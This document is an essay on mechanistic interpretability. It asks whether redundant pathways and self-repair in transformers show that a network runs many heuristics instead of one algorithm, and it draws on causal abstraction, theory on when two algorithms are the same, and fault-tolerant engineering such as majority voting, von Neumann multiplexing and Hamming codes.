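# Whether redundancy inside a neural network is compatible with one underlying algorithm

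## The inference from redundancy to a bundle of heuristics

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained weights carry out, so researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work it out by examining the network's insides. They measure its parts, switch some of them off and see what changes. They often find redundancy, meaning that more than one set of connected parts, or pathway, can produce the same result. Redundancy does not by itself show that a network has no single method, only a collection of rules of thumb that happen to cover the same ground. Aircraft builders, for example, duplicate computers so that one program keeps running if a computer fails.

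### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a series of layers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, has 12 layers. The model that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied at Google DeepMind in *The Hydra Effect* has 32.

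Each position in the text has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. A layer holds two sorts of component. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, while the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of simple units, the neurons) works on one position at a time. Neither sort overwrites the stream. A component computes something from the stream's present contents and adds the result, so that for layer l

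z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_l is the stream after the layer, a_l the joint output of the layer's heads and m_l the output of its MLP block. After the last layer a fixed table of weights converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities.

Because each component adds its output to the stream, every later component can use it, and a computation does not have to follow a single path. The final stream is a sum, so the logits are too, apart from one rescaling step at the end. An experimenter can therefore calculate how much each component contributes to a given token's score and check whether that contribution changes when another component is removed.

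To ablate a component of a neural network, an experimenter pauses the computation, replaces the component's output, and lets the rest run. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt. The usual measure of damage is how far the correct token's logit falls. Ablating one component tests whether the network needs it, and ablating everything except a component or group of components tests whether what remains is enough.

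A group that passes the second kind of test is roughly what the field calls a circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define it as a small selection of the network's components and connections that, run without the rest, does one task nearly as well as the whole model or at least recovers much of its performance. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks, and a connection runs from one to another when the second reads what the first added to the residual stream. They stress that the definition depends on the method, because a different rule for choosing connections, or different replacement values in the ablations, may lead the search to a different circuit for the same model and task. In the standard example, the model is given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" and should prefer "Anna" to "Tom" as the next word. GPT-2 small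 does this with a small part of its network.

### From the finding to the conclusion

Ablating a part of a language model that contributes strongly to the right answer often harms the answer much less than the size of that contribution would suggest. Later parts of the network change their own contributions and partly compensate for the ablation, without any retraining.

Researchers call this self-repair. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the middle of their model, changes further on restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating a component can even change which circuit carries the behaviour. Writers seldom spell out the argument that leads from here to a bundle of heuristics. Reconstructed, it runs:

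1. A trained network contains several pathways able to do one job.
2. Several pathways for one job are several procedures.
3. A system of several procedures has no unified algorithm.

These premises imply that the network has no unified algorithm, meaning no single procedure that accounts for its behaviour over the whole range of inputs in question. The usual next inference is that the network must be a bundle of heuristics. A heuristic is a simple rule that gives good answers on some kinds of input and not on others, and a bundle of heuristics is a system whose behaviour comes from many such rules with no general procedure behind them. This inference needs another premise, because a network might contain two procedures that are each fully general. Neither would then be a heuristic, and the network would have two good methods where one would be enough.

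Premise 1 has the best evidence, but it could mean either that several pathways can each do the job alone or that one pathway takes over when another fails. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, support the first reading. They searched GPT-2 for a subgraph that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, and were both right every time. But the second did not take over when the first failed. Switching off the first subgraph while leaving everything else running, including the second's other 1,193 connections, cut accuracy to 46 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give. Self-repair looks like evidence for the second reading, but this is open to dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation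 Is a Dose*, trace the recovery they measured to parts that were already opposing the ablated signal, which are neither copies of it nor rival procedures.

Researchers usually assume the second premise, that several pathways are several procedures, without arguing for it. Makou and colleagues report that structural differences between circuits "are commonly interpreted as evidence of distinct mechanisms", and they reject this interpretation. In a copying task, the circuits they extracted from common words and from rare words were wired differently, yet each worked on the other's words. Chen and colleagues come closer to accepting the interpretation. They describe their low-overlap subgraphs as competing mechanisms, but the difference they measure between the two is in wiring.

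The closest thing to a published statement of premise 3 is the title of *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study of how language models do arithmetic. The study starts with two possible explanations, robust, general algorithms and memorised training data. It finds a sparse set of important neurons, each of which detects a pattern in the numbers and promotes the answers that fit it. The title implies that because the models use many small rules, they have no algorithm.

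### Two ways to stop the argument

The objection from engineering applies only to the second premise. Suppose an aircraft carries three identical flight computers running identical software. There are three pathways for one job, as premise 1 requires, but only one procedure, so the question of what several procedures add up to does not arise. Each computer is a copy of the others in the sense that it carries out the same algorithm at a stated level of description. The level has to be stated because no two physical machines match in every detail, and what makes two procedures the same is a separate problem. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, restates the vision scientist David Marr's point that knowing an implementation does not determine the algorithm. Two pathways with different wiring may therefore still be copies.

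This objection shows that premise 2 is not true in general, so redundancy alone does not establish that a network uses several procedures. Its proponents sometimes overlook that it gives no reason to think the pathways in any particular network are copies, which can only be established by examining that network.

Premise 3 can fail even when premise 2 holds. The built-in sorting routines in many programming languages use one method for short lists and another for long ones. The two methods are clearly different procedures, and they overlap because either could sort a short list. Yet the routine as a whole is one algorithm, because a fixed rule decides which method runs and the result is correct for every list.

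How much this example proves depends on what "unified" means. *Position* (2025), which calls for more work on the algorithms inside generative AI, gives the textbook definition of an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. By that standard a bundle of heuristics is also an algorithm, because it is a finite list of rules, and premise 3 is trivially false. If only a single undivided method counts as unified, premise 3 is true by definition, but the sorting routine then counts as a bundle, which is absurd. The interesting standard lies between these two and requires a general rule for how the parts divide the work and combine their results, so that the system gets unfamiliar cases right for the same reason it gets familiar ones right.

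### The "bag of heuristics" hypothesis

The strongest claim for a bundle of heuristics is in a 2024 LessWrong post. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function learned from the training data, such as a Boolean or arithmetic operation or a lookup. Every layer has many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. One heuristic might take "Michael Jordan" as input and write "basketball player" into the part of the residual stream that deals with occupations. The hypothesis is that this is a useful model of what neural networks compute in general, and that they handle new inputs by combining learned heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. The author is less sure of a second claim, that learning more heuristics and more ways of combining them would be enough for general intelligence.

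The author describes all this as theorising outside their own field and acknowledges that it leaves questions open. The hypothesis allows that language models may search or plan, but holds that heuristics implement the searching and planning. If heuristics can together implement a search, a network could consist entirely of heuristics at the level of its neurons and still run a single search procedure at the level of its behaviour. The post as written is therefore compatible with a unified algorithm, although its title may sound like the conclusion of the three-premise argument.

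The post mentions redundancy only in passing. The author remarks that backup heads, which take over in the name task when the main heads are removed, make sense if the network learned similar heuristics at the same time. This reasoning goes from heuristics to redundancy, so it treats redundancy as compatible with the hypothesis, not as proof of it. And if the heuristics are similar, the backups are close to copies, so the account does not depend on premise 2.

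The main weakness, which the author admits, is that anything can be decomposed into heuristics if the bag is big enough, and the hypothesis is then consistent with every possible observation. One commenter on the post suggested limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five heuristics below it or to pass on no more than 30 bits. The author preferred to wait for more experiments before committing to such limits, which is reasonable for a research programme but leaves the claim without much content in the meantime. Another commenter pointed out that logic gates are each easy to understand, but a computer built from them is nearly impossible to follow. The commenter was questioning the hope that heuristics will make networks legible, but the example also bears on premise 3, because a computer made only of gates can run a single program.

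Another exchange under the post concerns shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decodes a shift of 13 well, as stored rules would predict, since that shift is by far the most common in its training data. But it also did much better on a shift of one than stored rules would predict, and a commenter took this as a sign of a general method that loses accuracy with each extra step. The author replied that a heuristic for moving a letter by one place, chained a limited number of times, would produce the same pattern. The author then allowed that such a set of heuristics might meet the commenter's definition of an algorithm, and saw nothing wrong with that. By this point they agreed about nearly everything except the word "algorithm". They could still have differed over how far the chain extends, which is a question for experiment.

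### Why it matters

Theories of idealized agents, such as the standard theory of rational choice, describe a decision maker with one set of beliefs, one ranking of outcomes and one rule that selects the best available act given both. Much reasoning about how advanced AI systems would behave relies on this model, because such an agent is predictable even in untried situations. If a network is a bundle of heuristics, its behaviour in a new situation depends on which heuristics the situation triggers, and these may conflict. The bag-of-heuristics post predicts that models could keep becoming more economically useful while staying incoherent in other ways. A contributor to another LessWrong page, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, contrasts an "ultra-general learning algorithm" with the apparently fragmented heuristics of neural networks, and suggests that gradient descent, the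 usual training method, favours local structure because it improves the network in small steps. Evidence of a bundle would therefore count against applying theories of ideal agents to such systems. Evidence of a unified algorithm would be weaker support for applying them, since a network may have one clean procedure for adding numbers and none for choosing between goals.

### Two questions with four answers

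The three-premise argument conflates two questions, whether the redundant pathways are copies of each other and whether the system as a whole runs one algorithm. Any answer to the first is compatible with any answer to the second. The four everyday cases below are all redundant, since each still produces an answer when a person or component drops out.

A system can be redundant and still run one algorithm. Suppose three clerks add up the same column of takings by the same method, and their manager accepts any total that at least two of them agree on. The office is redundant because the clerks repeat the same calculation, but it runs only one algorithm.

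Redundant parts can all be copies of the same bundle of heuristics. Suppose every agent at a computer help desk works from the same card, which lists a fix to try for each symptom, such as checking the cable if the screen is black or restarting the printer if it stalls. Any agent can replace any other, but adding more agents would not bring the desk closer to a method of diagnosis. The same would be true of a network with several near-identical heads that all apply one crude rule, a case the reply from engineering tends to leave out.

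A ship's officer close to shore estimates the vessel's position from a satellite receiver, from compass bearings on two lighthouses, and from the speed and course since the last fix. These methods work differently and fail for different reasons. The officer plots all three estimates, weights each by its known error, and marks one position on the chart. If the receiver fails, the officer applies the same rule to the other two. Here premise 2 is true because the parts are diverse, but premise 3 is false because one procedure governs them.

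The argument's conclusion is true of a family whose members each have their own way of judging whether the milk is still good. One smells it, another reads the date on the carton, and a third goes by how long ago they remember buying it. Whoever opens the fridge decides. They would usually agree, so it hardly matters who checks, but no rule settles what happens when the smell and the date conflict.

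The answers can also vary within one system. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from game records alone. Experiments show that it keeps an internal record of the board and uses it to choose moves. It seems to rely on that record less in the last moves of a game, and the researchers who found this guessed that simpler heuristics become more efficient once the board is nearly full. If the guess is right, the network has something like a unified algorithm for the opening and middle of the game, but not for the whole game. Both questions can therefore be answered only for a stated range of inputs, and the question about copies also requires a stated level of description.

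## When two implementations count as one algorithm

The claim that two pathways run the same algorithm has no definite meaning until someone chooses a level of description, that is, which details to ignore.

The best-known scheme of levels comes from David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level covers what a system calculates and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. All cash registers add, so they are alike at the computational level. A mechanical register that works on decimal digits and carries to the next wheel shares its algorithm with a person adding on paper, though one uses gears and the other neurons. An electronic register that adds in binary gets the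 same totals using a different representation.

Arguments about copies in neural networks mostly concern Marr's middle level, but an algorithm can be described at that level in more or less detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training neural networks. Adam is a version of it with a particular rule for updating the weights, and a program that runs Adam also needs a learning rate, the number that scales each update. Two programs that run Adam with different learning rates use the same algorithm if the description stops at "Adam", but different algorithms if it includes the learning rate.

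### Why no single standard fits

The logician Richard Shore once asked for a formal definition of "algorithm" that would settle when two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm. He called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky", and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that it is. Shore wanted an equivalence relation, a rule that sorts all programs into separate groups, so that if program A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C.

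Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how judgements vary. The usual modern version replaces the larger number with the remainder after division by the smaller, so 48 and 18 become 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, and the answer is 6. Euclid subtracted repeatedly, which takes more steps but needs no division. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. They use the same name for a variant that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number, even though its intermediate states may all be different.

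A very detailed description does not settle the matter either, because it can erase a difference that some people care about. On a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's method become the same program.

Whether two implementations count as one algorithm also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose one program's output is the input of another. A computer can store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but takes memory, or recompute each character when the second program needs it, which is slow but takes very little memory. These are different algorithms to someone short of memory, but someone with plenty can treat the choice as an implementation detail. Blass and colleagues conclude that different purposes give different notions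 of sameness, though one can still adopt a single notion for a particular purpose. For example, *Execution traces and reduction sequences*, a 2023 paper on functional programs, identifies an algorithm with a set of execution traces. Under this definition, two differently written programs that both return a true-or-false value unchanged count as one algorithm.

### Four hard cases

Renaming a program's variables leaves its algorithm the same on almost any view. Blass and colleagues find an exception, since a compiler may crash if the names are extremely long. The exact counterpart in a neural network is swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, which leaves every output unchanged.

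*A loop and its unrolled form.* A loop that adds four numbers repeats one instruction four times, while the unrolled form writes the instruction out four times. Both produce the same running totals in the same order, but only the loop can also add five numbers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so any repetition within one pass has to be unrolled, and the number of layers limits how often it can repeat a step. For example, the chained one-place letter shift in the argument about ciphers is the same procedure as the general one up to some length, after which it stops.

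Merge sort and quicksort both put a list in order. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, merge sort splits the list by position, sorts the halves into (2, 5) and (1, 8), and merges them. Quicksort picks a number, say 5, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts each group. The two methods produce the same output for every list but go through different intermediate lists, so they are the same at the computational level and different at the algorithmic level.

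The boundary between algorithms can be unclear. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small piles, ordering each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the piles in pairs. This is merge sort if each pile has one paper and insertion sort if the whole class is in one pile. Few people would say that adding one paper to a pile makes a new algorithm. Quicksort programs commonly use insertion sort for small groups, and gradually raising the size limit for those groups turns quicksort into insertion sort. For a list of fixed length, small changes can therefore turn merge sort into quicksort. A researcher who treats each pair of neighbouring cases as the same algorithm can end up equating procedures that nobody would equate directly.

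A routine can multiply 8 by 7 by adding up seven eights, while a lookup table can store the hundred products of one-digit numbers. Both give the same outputs for all one-digit inputs. But only the routine has a running total, and changing that total from 24 to 25 after the third addition makes the answer 57 instead of 56. Long multiplication, as children learn it, combines the two methods by looking up the products of single digits and following a procedure for everything else.

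Blass and colleagues describe a similar pair. One program reaches its answer through six yes-or-no questions, each depending on the last. The other reads all 63 values that any question might concern and uses a table with an entry for each of their 2^63 combinations. If the description covers only the state before and after, the programs are identical. They advise anyone who cares about the difference to add it to the description, for example by recording which values the program has read.

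### Causal abstraction

A trained network has no source code where researchers could look for a running total, so they form a hypothesis about the intermediate variables and test it by changing the network's internal values, as in the multiplication example. Causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, defines what has to match for a simple model to count as a correct description of a complicated system.

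Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. It has three stages:

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Here the model first computes S = x + y and then the output S + z.
2. Choose a map, also called an alignment, from the network to the model. It assigns to S some site in the network, such as a group of neurons, and says which activations (the numbers that the neurons produce) stand for which value of S.
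3. Check that changing the site affects the network's output in the way that changing S affects the model's.

The third stage uses interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the one computed on another input. The network receives 1, 2, 3 and should answer 6. The experimenter then runs it on 4, 5, 6 and saves the activations at the site, which should represent x + y = 9. Finally, the experimenter runs 1, 2, 3 again with the saved activations swapped in. If the site holds x + y, the answer should now be 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis passes if the network and the model agree on all pairs of inputs, of which there are a million for three digits.

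One pair of inputs would not be enough, because a network that added y and z first would also answer 12 (1 + 5 + 6), and so would one that added x and z first. With 4, 6, 9 as the second input, the answer is 13 if the site holds x + y, 16 if it holds y + z, 15 if it holds x + z, and 19 if it already holds the whole sum. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, scores these rival models at each layer of GPT-2 small, treating them as descriptions that may be only partly right.

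The general condition, in the form that Geiger, Harding and Icard give, is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H the high-level model, i an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the model, and τ the map from the network's states to the model's. "Run" means computing every variable. Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the model.

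Real networks rarely satisfy this perfectly, so researchers report a score. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interchange interventions in which the network and the model give the same output. If the two inputs to each intervention are always the same, the score equals ordinary accuracy, so the method adds information only when they differ. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that gets every answer right but fails under one alignment. This is evidence against that alignment but does not rule out others. The paper's method for finding a better one, distributed alignment search, trains a map that can identify a variable spread over many neurons.

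*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and a model may agree under all matching interventions without showing where in the network each high-level variable is. Constructive abstraction, the stricter form, solves this by giving each variable its own block of the network, with no overlap.

Redundancy complicates the test. Suppose the adding network holds x + y at two sites and uses their average. Swapping in the values from 4, 5, 6 at one site moves the answer only from 6 to 9, so the experimenter might wrongly reject a correct hypothesis. Swapping them in at both sites gives 12. Two copies would produce this pattern, in which swapping either site alone has the same partial effect and swapping both has the full effect.

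### When the map does the work

An early proposal in philosophy was that a physical system implements a computation if some map takes the system's states to those of the computation. Critics replied with triviality arguments, objecting that such maps are too easy to find. Causal abstraction also requires the match to hold under interventions, but it still leaves open the central question of which maps to allow.

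A small example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows why that matters. The task is to decide, given four bits, whether the first pair matches if and only if the second pair does. One circuit computes B1 (whether the first pair matches), then B2 (whether the second does), then compares them. Another computes B1 and, separately, the final answer directly from all four bits, then passes the answer on. The second circuit never computes B2. But B2 can be worked out from B1 and the answer, so a map that does this calculation turns the second circuit into the first and satisfies the condition above exactly, although the map now computes part of the algorithm.

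Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, that each possible output can be reached from some activations in every layer, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, and that the network solves the task. Any algorithm for the task then matches the network under some map. Roughly, this is because the activations identify the input, so the map can calculate from them any variable the algorithm uses. After an intervention, it can write back activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Under such maps, the multiplication routine and the lookup table would both be correct descriptions of the same network.

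Their experiments test whether a training process can find such maps in practice. For a version of the matching task with lists of numbers in place of bits, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons and compared maps of increasing flexibility. The most flexible map scored above 80 per cent on untrained networks, where guessing would give about half. They then tested Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on picking the right name. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the two names recur. Flexible maps scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size, and could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

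In practice, though, the maps did not always achieve what the theorem allows. For the matching-task algorithm that only carries the first item forward, the score stayed near half even with flexible maps. The map could fit that algorithm on 1,000 examples, but not on the usual 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, meaning that they fit particular cases without capturing a rule.

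### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues take the opposite approach, allowing only simple maps and asking how many explanations remain. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network is small enough that they could check the candidate explanations exhaustively, which they did in two ways.

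In the first approach, they ran every subnetwork on its own and kept the 85 that got every answer right. They then listed every way to label each one's neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in all. In the second, they began with two candidate formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for the formulas' intermediate values with a perfect interchange score. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each formula. Because the network has only six hidden neurons, the 85 subnetworks must overlap heavily, so they are not independent backups.

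One neuron in another of their XOR networks can be read as two different logic gates, depending on where the line between "true" and "false" activations is drawn. If the line is near zero, the neuron is a gate that is true unless both inputs are true. If the line is at 0.32, it is a gate that is true only when neither input is. Both lines give a consistent reading because the neuron's activation evidently differs according to whether none, one or both of the inputs are true, but the two readings conflict about what the neuron represents.

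Some of the counted conflicts are less serious. Two of the 24 readings of one circuit differ only at the output neuron, over whether the last gate uses a neuron that could not change the answer on any of the four inputs. Many people would call these one algorithm, and by that standard the totals overstate the disagreement.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and by the algorithm-first search from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Enumeration on this scale is impossible in a language model. They accept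 that their toy results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears there has to show why.

### Replies

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can only weight and add activations, so it cannot compute much of the algorithm itself. In the name task, linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their score rose as the model improved. But some networks appear to encode information in ways that no linear map can read, so a search limited to linear maps would miss real variables in them. *Parasite Features* (2026) also shows that some linear maps find features that combine causally unrelated parts of a network and so imitate the hypothesized variable. In one of its tests, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

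A second reply requires the map to work on inputs not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names not used to fit them, the most flexible maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model they still scored perfectly, and linear maps did reasonably well. This is the best evidence that the method can distinguish a network that has learned a procedure from one that has not, but it comes from one task and one size of model. It also does not settle which of two algorithms a trained network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that the question of which maps to admit is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

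Neither reply answers Méloux and colleagues, whose explanations already use simple maps on a task with only four distinct inputs. They consider preferring the simplest explanation, but this did not single one out in their experiments. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once helped somewhat. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, but showed no clear change after that. Another option is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Likewise, several explanations of a network may be acceptable if they are needed only to predict or control it.

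That pragmatic answer is less satisfying when the question is whether two pathways are copies, because the verdict may depend on which explanation one picks. But the question is easier in one respect, since it requires only a description that fits both pathways under the same rules and could have failed to fit, rather than the one true description of either.

### The working criterion

Two pathways are copies if, at a level of description chosen in advance, they compute the same intermediate variables in the same causal order over the same inputs.

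The level has to include at least one intermediate variable. If it covers only inputs and outputs, any two pathways with the same results count as copies, and the comparison can't tell them apart. Naming the level in advance prevents a researcher from choosing one after seeing where the pathways agree or differ. The multiplication routine and the lookup table are not copies at the level of running totals, and merge sort and quicksort are not copies at the level of intermediate lists. The clock and pizza algorithms, two ways networks add numbers that wrap around like the hours of a day, also differ in their intermediate values. A program and a version of it with the variables renamed are copies at any level that ignores names.

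The condition on order separates the two circuits for matching pairs, as long as the map is not allowed to compute B2 itself. Researchers should therefore use the same family of maps for both pathways and check that the fit holds on inputs they did not use to find it. They also need a control where the method should find a difference. For example, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules to check that their tests could distinguish the rules.

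Under the condition on inputs, two implementations can count as one algorithm for some inputs and not for others. A loop and its unrolled form are copies for lists of up to four numbers, but for longer lists the unrolled form gives no answer to compare with the loop's. Two pathways in a network may likewise use the same procedure on short sums and different procedures on long ones.

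## Copies, codes and diverse designs in fault-tolerant systems

Engineers who designed a machine can tell whether its redundant parts are copies. Fault-tolerant machines are therefore useful for testing whether redundancy implies that a system uses several procedures.

### Three units and a vote

Suppose three identical units each work out the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a voter passes on whichever answer at least two of them give. Let R be the probability that a single unit is right. Assume for now that the units fail independently of each other and that the voter never fails. The system gives the right answer if all three units are right, which has probability R³. It also does so if exactly two are right, which can happen in three ways, each with probability R²(1 − R). So

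R_system = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

If R is 0.9, this comes to 2.43 − 1.458 = 0.972, so voting cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to under 3. If R is 0.4, it comes to 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352, which is worse than a single unit. At 0.5 the vote makes no difference. Adding units strengthens the effect in both directions. With five units, the system is right 99.1 per cent of the time when R is 0.9, but only 31.7 per cent when R is 0.4. Copying therefore helps only if each unit is right more than half the time.

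Like the aircraft's three flight computers, these units all run one program. An experimenter who didn't know the design might try ablation. At R = 0.9, all three units are right 73 per cent of the time, and switching off any one of them then leaves the answer unchanged. Each unit would look dispensable, although the system has only one method.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

No real voter is perfect. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, dropped that assumption. In his model every basic component, including those that take the votes, gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else. If each of the three signals entering a vote is wrong with probability η, the result is wrong with probability

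η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The second bracket is the voting formula applied to errors instead of correct answers. The result is wrong if most of the signals are wrong and the voter works, or if most are right and the voter fails. If each signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a voter that fails 1 per cent of the time reduces the error rate to 3.7 per cent, but one that fails 8 per cent of the time raises it to 10.4 per cent.

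If a machine repeats the vote many times, the error rate settles at a stable value a little above ε, provided ε is below one sixth. With a less reliable voter, the error rate approaches one half, where the output carries no information about the right answer.

Protecting a whole computation in this way roughly triples the number of components with every step in the longest chain of operations, because each vote needs three separate copies of everything that came before it, and each of those copies needs its own votes. A chain of 160 steps, which von Neumann did not consider excessive for an ordinary calculation, would need about 2 × 10^76 components, more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

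He then described multiplexing, a method that needs fewer components. It replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that are meant to carry the same signal. If at least 93 per cent of the wires in a bundle are active, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7 per cent are, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. N components carry out each operation in parallel, one for each wire in the output bundle.

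An operation on two bundles can add their errors together, so a restoring stage follows each operation. In the simplest version, every wire splits into three, the branches are scrambled in a fixed pattern, and N majority components each take three of them and output the majority value. If a fifth of the wires are wrong, about a tenth are wrong after one restoring stage and 3 per cent after two. Without the scrambling, each component would receive three branches of the same wire, which always carry the same value, so it would correct nothing.

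The number of wires needed is large, but it grows slowly as the required reliability rises. With components that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 per cent of the time, one of 10,000 wires a few times in ten billion, and one of 20,000 wires less than once in 10^18. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He called this impractical for the technology of the time.

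His method starts with a network designed as if every component were perfect. The builder then replaces each wire with a bundle of wires and each component with a group of components. Adding this redundancy doesn't change the algorithm, which was already set by the original design.

Someone who had only the finished machine might still find it hard to see. No single wire matters, and the machine cannot be divided into N complete pathways running side by side, because the scrambling sends each signal to different places at every stage. Only the individual steps are copied. An interchange intervention on a few wires would have no effect on the output, since the restoring stages would correct the change. To change what a bundle stands for, the experimenter would have to swap the values on most of its wires. In the earlier example of a network that averages two copies of a running total, by contrast,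 swapping either copy alone moved the answer part of the way. How redundant copies respond to the same test can therefore depend on how the machine combines them.

### Codes

Besides copying, an error-correcting code can protect a message by adding extra symbols, computed from the message, that let a receiver find and correct errors. The Hamming (7,4) code, for example, uses seven bits to carry a four-bit message.

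The message bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the other three positions hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even. Check A, in position 1, covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Check B, in position 2, covers 2, 3, 6 and 7. Check C, in position 4, covers 4, 5, 6 and 7.

Take the message 1011. Positions 3, 5 and 7 hold 1, 0 and 1, which is an even number of ones, so check A is 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold three ones, so check B is 1 to make the total even. Positions 5, 6 and 7 hold 0, 1 and 1, so check C is 0. Suppose interference then flips the bit in position 6.

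| Position | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 | 4 (C) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Received | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The receiver counts the ones in each group again. Group A has two, which is even as it should be, but group B has three and group C has one. Only position 6 belongs to groups B and C and not to A, so the receiver flips that bit back and recovers 1011. The positions are numbered so that adding the positions of the check bits for the failed groups gives the position of the error, here 2 + 4 = 6.

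The code can correct only one error. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check A fails, and the receiver wrongly flips position 1 and reads the message as 1000. But the code needs only seven bits, while sending each message bit three times takes twelve. If each bit arrives correctly with probability 0.9, an unprotected four-bit message arrives intact 66 per cent of the time. The Hamming code raises that to 85 per cent, and triplication to 89.

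None of the check bits duplicates a message bit, since each depends on three of them. Yet a receiver can rebuild any single lost bit from the others, often in more than one way. The bit in position 6 can be calculated from positions 2, 3 and 7, or from positions 4, 5 and 7. These two calculations use different sets of bits and different checks, so they are not copies at a level of description that includes those details. They still belong to one scheme, because the designer chose the three groups together so that each position would have its own pattern of failed checks. Check A alone can show that a bit in its group has changed, but not which one. The second premise of the argument from redundancy is true of this code, since its parts do different things, but the third is false.

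A redundant part may even be a heuristic. Bookkeepers used to check sums by "casting out nines", which means adding up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left. For 38 + 47 = 85, 38 and 47 each give 2, which add up to 4, and 85 also gives 4. A wrong answer of 95 gives 5 and fails the test, but a wrong answer of 58 passes because it also gives 4. The check is quick but fallible, and it uses a different method from the addition, yet a bookkeeper who redoes every sum that fails it is following one procedure.

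### One error in every copy

Three units that run the same program on the same input all make the same mistake if the fault is in the program. If one input in a hundred triggers a programming error, adding more copies can't raise the system's reliability above 99 per cent. Engineers call this common-mode failure, the failure of several redundant parts at once from one cause.

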